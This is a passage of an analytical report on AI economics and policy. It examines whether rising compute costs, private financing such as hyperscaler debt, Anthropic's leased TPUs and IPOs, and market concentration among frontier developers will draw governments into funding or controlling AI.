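If most new compute went to paying customers, the forecast that rising costs will lead to state-backed racing would be much less convincing. A developer could add capacity as sales grew, so a higher compute bill would usually come with higher revenue. Private companies could then afford to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, much as a supermarket chain can afford to buy more food as it sells more.

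Compute is harder to buy in small steps than food, though. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want. If they buy too little, customers hit usage limits and leave, and if they buy too much, the unused capacity cuts into profits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much.

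Developers can rent computing at short notice, but it costs more, and short-term contracts pushed up Anthropic's third-quarter bill. The alternative is a long contract. Sacra puts Anthropic's payments under its compute commitments at $69.8 billion for the year from October 2026. By the end of September, Anthropic's customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, and Kahn notes that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $80 billion a year in October, enough to cover those payments if it lasts. But buying capacity for customers who haven't arrived yet is also speculative, even if every chip will eventually do paid work.

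The risk is lower because many of the chips can switch between serving customers and research. Anthropic has built software that assigns work across the different chips it rents. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this software as the product of years of investment. Axios reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, so research can use chips that customers leave idle. Compute that a cloud company runs for its own customers doesn't offer this flexibility, because the developer may not control it.

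This flexibility favours developers with many customers. A company with no sales would have to pay the full cost of its research computers and would have nobody to sell spare capacity to, except perhaps other developers. A new state laboratory would start in that position, so the same research programme would probably cost a government more than it costs Anthropic or OpenAI.

### When it makes the case for public money stronger

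Reinforcement learning and AI-driven research, by contrast, could push spending beyond what revenue covers. Agents can run experiments around the clock, and a developer can always start more of them. Customer demand limits how much inference a company can sell, but only its budget and its researchers' ideas limit how much it can use internally. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the developer running the most agents might pull ahead, and each competitor would have a reason to spend more than it earns, possibly more than private investors could supply.

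Ord explains how such research could succeed, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The program used a large amount of computation to search for good moves, then trained its network to pick those moves without the search. The improved network made the next round of searching better, and the cycle repeated. Within 72 hours, the program could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated a world champion. Developers could try the same with language models by letting a model reason at great length, then training its successor to reach the same answers directly. Ord stresses that this might stall quickly. The rules of Go determine who has won, but most work has no such clear test of success.

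Governments may also want inference for themselves. Ord expects that users with more money will be able to buy better answers from the same model, because results on some hard tasks improve with a thousand times the usual compute. These tasks include mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Searching software for security flaws is similar, and intelligence agencies have large budgets for it. An agency could get far more out of a commercial model than an ordinary customer does, without training its own.

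At first this would only make the state a big customer, and its payments would help keep the developer private. But an agency couldn't accept the usage caps that Anthropic's customers have faced at busy times, especially during a crisis. It would probably want reserved chips, or a legal right to priority when capacity is short. The state would then have a say, for security reasons, in how a developer divides its compute, even if the developer had no shortage of private money.

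### Ord's case that inference changes governance

Ord's larger argument is about what governments can see and control, and it depends on where the extra inference happens. If it happens mostly when customers use a model, he expects that small developers might have more room to compete. Software industries tend to end up with a few large firms because development is expensive and each additional customer costs little to serve, but expensive inference would raise the cost of each customer. He also expects developers to need enormous sites less, since inference can run in many separate places, and governments would then lose some of the influence they have through approving power plants.

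Ord's prediction about small developers looks weak against the 2026 accounts. At an 85% margin, serving a customer costs Anthropic little compared with what the customer pays, so its business still resembles software. OpenAI's 39% fits Ord's argument better. Epoch AI also expects the two companies' share of the world's AI compute to grow, partly because they have attracted many customers for coding and other agent work. Ord could answer that margins depend on prices, and competition may push today's prices down. Developers still want large sites for training, so power approvals still bring influence.

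His point about stolen models has held up better. A state that stole a competitor's model would still have to pay for the inference to use it widely, which could cost much more than training did. Likewise, not everyone who downloads an open-weight model can afford to run it at full strength. In a race between states, chips for inference would then matter as much as access to the best model.

Inference also undermines rules based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold, could then use 10,000 times as much inference and perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷. Ord acknowledges that many ways of using more inference stop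 improving performance long before that point, but he expects developers to keep raising the limit.

If the developer instead uses the extra inference for its own research, the problem for governments is secrecy. The AI Act's oversight begins when a company deploys a model, so a developer could build several generations of better systems before officials or the public had tried any of them. Ord proposes requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and what they plan next. A government that doubted those disclosures would have a reason to put its own people inside the company, even if the company had never asked for government money.

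## Can private capital keep paying?

For most of the AI boom, the hyperscalers used their own profits to buy the chips and build the data centers that Anthropic and OpenAI rent. Those profits no longer cover the full cost, so more of the money now comes from lenders and shareholders.

### The hyperscalers' own cash

Vanguard, the investment company, puts the hyperscalers' capital expenditure at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared capital expenditure at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests anything. It fitted a constant growth rate to each measure, using quarterly filings from mid-2023 to early 2026, and found that operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and capital expenditure about 70%. If those trends continue, the five companies'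 combined capital expenditure will overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and their combined free cash flow will fall to zero.

The date is approximate. Starting the cash-flow trend in a different quarter moves the crossing anywhere between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, and a seasonal adjustment delays it by about a quarter. The date also varies widely by company. On Epoch's trends, Oracle had already crossed and Amazon was crossing, while Alphabet and Meta would follow during 2027 and Microsoft in late 2028. The analysis counts only cash payments, so it largely leaves out equipment on long leases. Epoch also extended both trends without modelling whether the new data centres would make cash flow grow faster, as they are meant to.

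Company results have mostly confirmed that free cash flow is shrinking. Amazon's free cash flow for the year to March 2026 was $1.2 billion, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). In July, FactSet (2026) expected free cash flow to be close to zero or negative in the 2026 financial year for all the companies except Alphabet and Microsoft. By late October, the news report *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) gave negative free cash flow for both Alphabet and Meta, earlier than Epoch's trends implied for either company.

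A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. But it has to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building. How much money it needs depends on whether spending slows. The table assumes that the five companies generate $700 billion of operating cash in 2026 and that this cash grows 23% a year. It compares capital expenditure that keeps growing 70% a year with the analysts' forecasts that Vanguard compiled.

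| Year | Operating cash flow | Spending if it grows 70% a year | Shortfall | Spending on analysts' forecasts | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $700 billion | $700 billion | None | $777 billion | $77 billion |
| 2027 | $860 billion | $1,190 billion | $330 billion | $1,100 billion | $240 billion |
| 2028 | $1,060 billion | $2,020 billion | $960 billion | $1,200 billion | $140 billion |
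| 2029 | $1,300 billion | $3,440 billion | $2,140 billion | $1,100 billion | None |

If analysts' forecasts are right, the hyperscalers will stop needing outside money after about three years. But if the spending trend continues, they will need more outside money in 2028 alone than the roughly $700 billion of debt they owe today. Analysts have underestimated spending before. The Next Web reports that their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July.

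### Shares, bonds, private credit and leases

In June 2026, Alphabet raised $84.75 billion in the largest share sale ever by a company already on the stock market. FactSet notes that $40 billion of this mainly covers taxes on employees' share awards, so only about half was new money for uses such as data centres.

The five companies are funding more of their investment with bonds and other debt. The annual increase in their debt equalled 9% of capital expenditure in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the year to mid-2026. Four of them still owe roughly one year's earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) or less, which is low for companies of their size. The fifth, Oracle, has borrowed heavily to build capacity for OpenAI, and in July the rating agency S&P cut its credit rating to the lowest investment grade. There are small signs that bond buyers are becoming pickier. Investors bid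 for 2.5 times the amount on offer in a recent $25 billion Amazon bond issue, compared with 3.2 times in its March issue.

Private credit is lending by specialised funds that negotiate directly with the borrower and usually hold the loan until it is repaid. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, found that these funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing, and estimated that the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. That is a modest part of what the industry may need. Industry estimates in a December 2025 Bank of England report, quoted by Newswav, put AI infrastructure spending at more than $5 trillion over five years, with large technology firms raising about half of their share from external sources. If half of the whole amount came from external sources, the growth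 in private credit would cover less than a fifth of that external funding.

Hyperscalers also lease data centres that other companies build. Typically, a company created for the project borrows the money to build the data centre and owns it, and the hyperscaler signs a long lease whose rent repays the lenders. The hyperscaler often holds a minority stake and may guarantee some of the payments, but most of the debt stays off its accounts. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls this "shadow borrowing". According to FactSet, the five companies have signed about $820 billion of leases that haven't started yet, which is more than all the debt they report.

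### How Anthropic leased $35 billion of chips

Supplier guarantees have let even a young company use other people's money on this scale. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan. Investors committed much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

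The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. A company set up for the deal, rather than Anthropic itself, borrows this money from investors led by Apollo's funds, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the amount they have lent stays roughly in line with the equipment they could seize.

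The debt has three parts, called tranches. The $6 billion A1 tranche pays one percentage point more than US government bonds, and the $24 billion A2 tranche pays 5.75%. Lenders in both are repaid before those in the $4.5 billion B tranche, which pays 8.5%. Broadcom has given the A1 and A2 lenders a backstop, a promise to cover losses that remain after a default and a sale of the chips. Broadcom would reportedly have to pay at most $29 billion.

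Broadcom's backstop is probably worth less than the gap of 2.75 percentage points between the A2 and B rates, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. A2 lenders get their money back before B lenders, so they would accept a lower rate even without Broadcom. The gap also doesn't measure how much Anthropic could have raised without help. Investors lent $4.5 billion at 8.5% with no guarantee, but they might have refused to lend eight times as much on the same terms.

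Project companies at five other sites borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site, for example, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. The protection for each lease begins only when that lease starts. Until then, the lenders depend on the developer, TeraWulf, to finish the buildings, which may be one reason they charge 7.75% interest.

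### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic stopped paying for the TPUs, Broadcom could take over the lease, perhaps bringing in another user for the chips, or arrange a sale of the racks. The table shows the losses at three invented sale prices, assuming the full $34.5 billion was still owed. Actual losses would probably be smaller, because Anthropic will have repaid some of the debt before the lenders release the last of the money.

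| The racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $17 billion | $13 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The chips would be most likely to sell cheaply in a general AI slump, when Broadcom would also be losing orders. Google would face a similar problem, owing money on the data centres while it lost a large customer and its Anthropic shares fell.

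*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports a warning in the company's prospectus that failing to meet certain obligations could also put it in default on other agreements. One equipment lease commits Anthropic to $125.2 billion of rent over five years, or about $25 billion a year, which is more than a third of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The TPU and data-centre deals don't involve taxpayers, so the direct losses would fall on Broadcom, Google and the funds, insurers and banks that lent the money.

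Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the TPU deal as the first in a programme of more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, for customers including OpenAI. If every gigawatt needed about as much debt as in the first deal, with the same share guaranteed, the programme would require roughly $700 billion in loans and $600 billion in guarantees. Broadcom probably couldn't guarantee that much alone. Epoch expects later deals to become larger and cheaper as lenders see payments arrive, but the full programme would need either more guarantors or lenders willing to go without guarantees.

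### One record listing and one smaller round

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, the most in any stock-market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX set the previous record, $75 billion, in June. Anthropic's shares sold for $83 each, opened at $111.50 and were trading at around $95 that afternoon. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors.

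The listing added to an already large reserve. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by its October prospectus and still had $131 billion. With the proceeds of the listing, it could cover about three years of compute commitments at the coming year's level, even with no revenue. Franzen reports an operating loss of only $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but almost all of it came from accounting charges, mainly because Anthropic's rising valuation increased the recorded value of notes it had issued to investors.

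OpenAI has found it harder to raise money. In June it filed confidentially to go public (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). In September it sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors offered less than it expected, and it lowered the targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. By early November it had secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Investors from the United Arab Emirates, where state funds hold much of the money, are leading the round with the American firm Coatue. The round was still incomplete on 1 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

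Even the full $20 billion would cover only half of the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2027, so the listing matters a great deal. But investors still have money, since they bought a record number of Anthropic shares within three weeks of cutting their offers to OpenAI. They seem to have become choosier about which developer they fund. If the listing also disappointed, OpenAI would have to cut spending or find a richer partner while Anthropic kept growing.

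### The guarantee that OpenAI disowned

OpenAI came close to asking for public support in November 2025. At a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, talked about bringing together banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments to finance its chips. She said a government guarantee could lower borrowing costs and let OpenAI borrow more against the same equipment. OpenAI was then planning about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments over eight years, and its revenue was running at roughly $20 billion a year.

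The idea met immediate hostility. That night Friar wrote that OpenAI wasn't seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions.

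Altman's denial did not rule out other kinds of help. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, and he supported the idea of governments building and owning computing capacity for their own use. In a letter on 27 October, OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers.

In Anthropic's case, Broadcom and Google made loans cheaper and larger, which is what Friar had wanted a government to do. The dispute therefore supports the forecast only in part. A developer's finance chief did think of the state when costs ran far ahead of revenue, but she wanted it to make private money cheaper, and private money was still available when the state refused. Sacks's reason for refusing would also be less convincing if only one or two developers were left.

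### Why the money might stop

The BIS gave the bleakest official assessment in its June 2026 annual report. It was concerned about circular financing, in which hyperscalers buy stakes in AI developers that commit to buying computing from them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*). If a developer's revenue disappointed, its cloud provider would lose sales and its stake would lose value. The BIS also warned that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to several lenders. Some leases also contain exit clauses that would let a hyperscaler leave the building's owner with debts and no tenant.

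Each AI company expects only a few winners and wants to commit early, so together they spend more than they would if they could coordinate. *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper from July 2026, estimates from a model that the sector is investing about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or around three times if demand responds less to lower prices. At the lower figure, about $260 billion of the hyperscalers' $777 billion investment in 2026 would be excess. Both estimates depend on how well the model predicts future demand. The paper also finds that a larger boom leads to a deeper bust, and that trouble at one firm could spread to others through their financial ties.

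A fall in the stock market could make private funding harder to raise even if AI revenue held up. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) described the share prices of American AI companies as particularly stretched and said doubts about returns had already led to selling. By the committee's June meeting, some weaknesses in share prices and private credit had become more pronounced, and investors were borrowing much more to buy shares. In late October, AI shares fell sharply after several technology companies reported or forecast less capital expenditure than analysts had expected.

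Aldasoro and colleagues were less worried in January, when they judged the risks to financial stability moderate. One reason was that AI investment was only about 1% of US GDP, similar to the American shale boom of the 2010s and half the size of the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom. That comparison is now out of date, because it used figures up to mid-2025 and Vanguard's total for the hyperscalers rose 87% between 2025 and 2026.

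The companies' finances give better reason for confidence. Four of the five hyperscalers have little debt compared with their earnings, so they could borrow a good deal more before lenders worried about repayment. FactSet also found that rental rates and second-hand prices were holding up for chips launched three to six years earlier. This helps lenders because the chips are their security, but rents and prices are holding up partly because chips are scarce, and a slump would end that shortage.

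Private investors can probably fund the spending path analysts project to 2030, and perhaps another year of the faster trend. If money ran short before 2028, it would more likely be because investors had lost confidence than because they could no longer pay.

### The private purse and the public one

The US government spends about $0.9 trillion a year on defence, out of about $1.9 trillion in discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 equals about 86% of the defence figure, and Vanguard's forecast of $1.1 trillion for 2027 would exceed it. Some of the hyperscalers' spending is outside the United States or for purposes other than AI, but the comparison still shows how little money a state could add.

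Suppose private investors stop at $1.2 trillion a year, the highest total in Vanguard's forecasts, and the US government adds as much as it spends on defence. The money available rises to $2.1 trillion, or 1.75 times as much. The time this buys depends on how fast costs are growing:

years gained = log(1.75) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If costs grow 70% a year, the government's money lasts about one year, and if they double every year, it lasts about ten months. It would last three years if costs grew 20% a year, but investors might well keep up with growth that slow. The range of costs that only a state can pay therefore looks narrow, at least for the whole industry.

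Even this much public money would be hard to find. An extra $0.9 trillion would increase the federal deficit by about half, and the BIS's *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026) warns that public debt is already at a record high. Very large spending increases are conceivable in Washington, since President Trump called in January 2026 for a $1.5 trillion defence budget. But AI would have to compete with ships and missiles for funding.

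The US government could keep a single AI developer going for several years without straining its budget, provided the cash the developer needed didn't grow fourfold each year. OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, which equals about 5% of US defence spending. The government couldn't easily replace the investors behind the whole industry.

### Rescue or a slower race

A crash would reduce what investors are willing to pay even if costs didn't rise, so it could leave a much wider gap for a government to fill. If the hyperscalers cut their spending from $777 billion to its 2025 level, the $361 billion cut would equal about 40% of US defence spending. The government could fund some of that if it wanted to.

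But a crash would also make frontier AI cheaper. Owners of completed data centres would need new tenants, so rents would fall. Memory prices would probably fall too, because there would be fewer orders for new chips. Developers with cash could then get more compute for less. If all of them cut research together, none would need public money to keep up with its American competitors. The lower spending forecasts in October were a mild version of this response.

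Governments would be more likely to step in if the crash threatened the financial system. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has warned that an AI bust could disrupt credit markets on a scale comparable to 2008 (The Next Web, 2026). Zhang Tao, a BIS official quoted by Lichtenberg, thinks it could unfold faster than earlier banking crises because so much of the lending comes from hedge funds and private credit. Central banks might then buy bonds or lend to struggling institutions. This would protect people who had lent to AI projects, but the AI race would remain private because the state wouldn't decide what the developers trained or receive their models.

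Officials would need a further reason to rescue a developer, such as the armed forces' reliance on its models. They might also fear that Chinese developers, which are only months behind, would keep spending while American ones cut back. If officials did step in, a relatively small amount of public money could buy a lot of control, because a company close to bankruptcy can't easily refuse conditions. If they saw no such reason to intervene, a crash would probably leave the race in private hands, with fewer new data centres and longer gaps between models.

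## Will rising costs leave only a few frontier developers?

Even if private investors can pay for frontier AI, they may not fund every developer. The forecast is that rising costs will leave only a few frontier developers.

### How entry costs limit the number of companies

Developing a frontier model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If too many companies divide the customers, some can't recover that cost, so they leave the market. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton worked out how many can stay. A sunk cost is money a company can't get back by leaving the market. A developer that quits can resell its chips, but it can't recover what it spent on experiments.

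Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, restate Sutton's simplest case. Customers spend a total of S, and each company pays a sunk cost of F to enter. If n equal companies share the market, each has sales of S/n. Competition also squeezes their margins, so that each keeps only 1/n of its sales as profit before the entry cost:

profit per company = (S ÷ n) × (1 ÷ n) = S ÷ n²

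Companies keep entering until this profit only just covers F, which gives:

n = √(S ÷ F)

Suppose customers spend $100 billion and entry costs $4 billion. Five companies survive, each earning a 20% margin on $20 billion of sales, which exactly covers the entry cost. If the entry cost quadruples to $16 billion and the market doesn't grow, the formula gives 2.5, so only two companies survive. With a third, each company's profit would be about $11 billion, too little to cover the entry cost. But if the market also quadruples, to $400 billion, five companies survive again.

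The outcome therefore depends on whether costs grow faster than sales. If costs quadrupled each year and sales doubled, a market with five companies could support two after two years and one after three. In 2026, though, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue has grown faster than their compute spending. At that rate the market could support more developers than before, although some of the two companies' new sales may have been taken from competitors.

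In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) applied this reasoning to AI. They argued that rising investment was quickly reducing the number of developers a market of a given size could support, pushing it towards natural monopoly, where only one company can cover its costs. They added that better models would also enlarge the market, and they couldn't tell which effect would be stronger. In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, Martens (2024) pointed out that developers can spread the cost of a large model by deriving smaller, cheaper ones from it.

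### When companies choose how much to spend

The formula treats the entry cost as fixed, like the price of a factory. But frontier developers decide how much to spend on research, and they spend more when there are more customers to win. Sutton found that in such markets, growth may not make room for more companies, because the existing ones spend the extra income on outdoing each other.

Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, illustrates this with companies that charge the same price and compete through advertising. Research spending can play the same part. If a company spends A, its share of the market is:

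market share = A^γ ÷ (the sum of A^γ for all the companies)

Here γ measures how strongly customers respond to the spending. At γ = 1.5, a company that spends twice as much as a competitor gets about 2.8 times as many customers. If γ is 1 or less, a growing market keeps making room for more companies. Above 1, there is a limit to their number, however large the market becomes:

maximum number of companies = γ ÷ (γ − 1)

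The limit is five companies at γ = 1.25, three at 1.5 and two at 2. Each company spends a fraction γ(n − 1)/n of its gross profit on the contest, and at the limit that fraction reaches 100%. Anthropic's plan to put its earnings into research closely resembles this. The value of γ for AI is unknown, and it probably differs between customers who need the best model and those who will accept a cheap one.

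Korinek and Vipra add that the number of frontier developers could shrink if AI speeds up AI research. Unless progress becomes harder at a similar rate, the developer with the best internal models would keep pulling further ahead and could end up as the only one left.

### The field has grown since 2023

So far, the number of developers near the frontier has risen. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described GPT-4 as having a large technical lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had made models better than the original GPT-4, which was then 20 months old.

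The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has an index that combines results from a set of difficult tests and covers the whole period since late 2022. According to its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), one or two developers at a time led the index for most of that period. For 2026, it is reasonable to count every developer whose best model is within nine points of the leader. Six qualified in mid-July: Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), Moonshot (57), SpaceXAI (54), and Z.ai and Meta (51 each). September scores from a revised version of the index, which the newsletter The Code archived, give at least five: Anthropic and OpenAI (53 each), Meta (48), and Z.ai and Moonshot (44 each).

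The nine-point rule doesn't work well for 2023, because models from that year score so low on today's tests that their order is unreliable. The count can also change within weeks. Google wasn't among the six in July, though in May its best model was close behind OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis' *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* had also placed Google among four developers at the top. Still, an increase from one or two developers to five or six is too large to be explained by the choice of test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the leading models "nearly indistinguishable".

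The field is much narrower when measured by sales. OpenAI's models, including those sold through Microsoft, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. OpenAI now shares the lead with Anthropic, but the leading Chinese companies still earn far less. A developer can come close to the frontier on tests without earning enough to stay there.

### Who has left, merged or failed to arrive

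Three American start-ups gave up developing frontier models independently in 2024. In March, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models was an important reason for all three. Each start-up turned to a richer company for money rather than to the government, as Woodward and Rogoyski would expect.

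xAI stayed in the race after SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026. The combined company released Grok 4.5 in July, and the laboratory can now draw on the money from SpaceX's stock-market listing. A rich company can also drop out of the leading group and return, as Meta did. Its Llama models had fallen more than a year behind, but in April 2026 its Muse Spark model scored within three points of the leader on Epoch AI's index.

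It has become harder for a start-up to join the frontier developers. Korinek and Vipra cited xAI, which had a top-three model 17 months after its founding in 2023, as evidence that the market was open to anyone who could afford it. In October 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch assessed several newer laboratories and found them all far behind. Thinking Machines' best model scored 26 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the top five models scored 54 to 58. Safe Superintelligence hadn't released a model. Ineffable Intelligence, which a former DeepMind research leader founded in late 2025, had raised $1.1 billion, about what Anthropic spent on research compute in a single month in the first half of 2026.

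FutureSearch's median estimate is that Reflection AI, another well-funded start-up, will reach the frontier in October 2031, though it thinks a larger company could buy Reflection first. Companies with another business to draw on have a better chance. A model from Xiaomi, which is best known for its phones, scored 46.

### Why followers can keep up

A follower can reach a given level of ability with far less training compute than the leader used. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Five months after Grok 4's release, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that scored one point lower on Epoch's index, with less than 1% of the training compute. Grok 4's training may have been unusually wasteful, and Epoch labels its estimate speculative. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released five months after GPT-5, also came within two points of it with about a tenth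 of the estimated compute. These figures leave out experiments, which use most of a developer's research compute, so the total savings could be larger or smaller.

Followers save money partly by learning from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a repeating pattern in which one laboratory jumps ahead, then others work out how it did so and catch up, faster with the help of distillation. It found that the time open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, take to catch up has halved with each new generation. A leader can slow this down by keeping its best model for internal use. Distillation also can't supply answers that no existing model can give, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

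Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, shows how quickly the gap between open-weight models and the leading model can narrow. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the best open-weight models at 44 on its index and the leading model at 60. A month later Kimi K3 scored 57, and it cost about half as much per task as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56. By September the gap had widened again to nine points, on a revised version of the index.

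Followers that offer cheap or free models could also shrink the leading group. If customers decide that these models are good enough, the leaders have less income to fund research. In Sutton's formula, the entry cost F stays high while the market for the best model shrinks. The market could then have many followers and only one or two leaders.

Cloud and chip companies help sustain several leaders by investing in competing laboratories. Google develops its own models and owns part of Anthropic. Microsoft has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. In China, Alibaba builds its own models and has invested in Moonshot. A cloud company has good reason to support several laboratories, since a single dominant one could bargain down the price it pays for computing. But these overlapping investments also mean that the six developers near the frontier depend on fewer than six independent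 sources of money.

### How far behind the followers are

How far followers trail the leading developers depends a good deal on the task. The gap looks small in average scores but is much larger on some difficult practical work.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models on general ability, since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | Four months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models on cyber ability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Six to seven months |
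| Chinese and American models on general ability, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | Seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 |
| Kimi K3 and the best closed models at taking full control through 41 software flaws, July 2026 (Woodward and Rogoyski) | None, against about 20 |

Results on tax work are equally lopsided. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test for AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 passed 0.4% and Kimi K3 passed none. The five large American developers each had a model that passed at least 3.2%, and no other developer's model passed more than 1.6%. By this measure, only those five would count as frontier developers.

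Measuring a lag in months can also hide how far ahead the leader is. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, Anthropic's best model scored nine points higher. A few months' delay hardly matters to a government that wants an AI system for routine office work, but it matters much more to one that fears an opponent will find software flaws first.

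### Whether a smaller field would bring in the state

A government would find two developers easier to supervise than six. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that a dispersed market would make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on safety practices. But it adds that a near-monopoly could weaken the government's bargaining position, if officials came to depend on one supplier that they couldn't allow to fail. Officials might want more control over such a company but have less power to get it. They would also still have to deal with open-weight models a few months behind the frontier, which no agreement with the leading developers would cover.

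Fear of monopoly gives the state another reason to act. Korinek and Vipra warn that whoever controlled a dominant, highly capable AI system could gain unprecedented power, well beyond the economy. The remedies they discuss include blocking mergers, requiring developers to share research, and making them serve all customers on equal terms, as electricity companies must. All of these increase state control without requiring the state to pay for AI development. Ford and Stern's work suggests that customers could do well even in a concentrated market. In their simulation, quality rose faster than prices even as the number of companies fell. Officials who wanted to break up an AI duopoly might therefore have to object to its power rather than its prices.

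The survivors would also need less public money. In the example with a $100 billion market and a $16 billion entry cost, each of the two remaining companies earns $25 billion and keeps $9 billion after paying for entry. Under Polo's formula with γ = 1.5, three companies would each spend their whole gross profit on the contest, while two would each spend 75% of it. Money is therefore tightest while there are still many competitors, and the shortage eases as companies leave. This counts against the forecast that the survivors will turn to the state because they can't afford to go on.

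A small field would still make any single failure harder for a government to accept. David Sacks has argued against a federal bailout on the grounds that other developers would replace one that failed. This is convincing with five or six developers near the frontier, but if there were only two, a failure would leave a monopoly, and so would a sale to the survivor. The government could look for a buyer outside AI or let a cloud company take over. If neither worked, it might lend the developer money itself, and it could then demand a say in which models the developer trained and who received them.

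## Does the need for electricity draw states in?

A developer needs the consent of public authorities to run a large data centre on grid power. Private companies own most American power plants and lines, but governments license them, regulate what they charge and set the terms on which new customers connect. Electricity could therefore bring the state into frontier AI even if developers can raise all the money they need from private investors.

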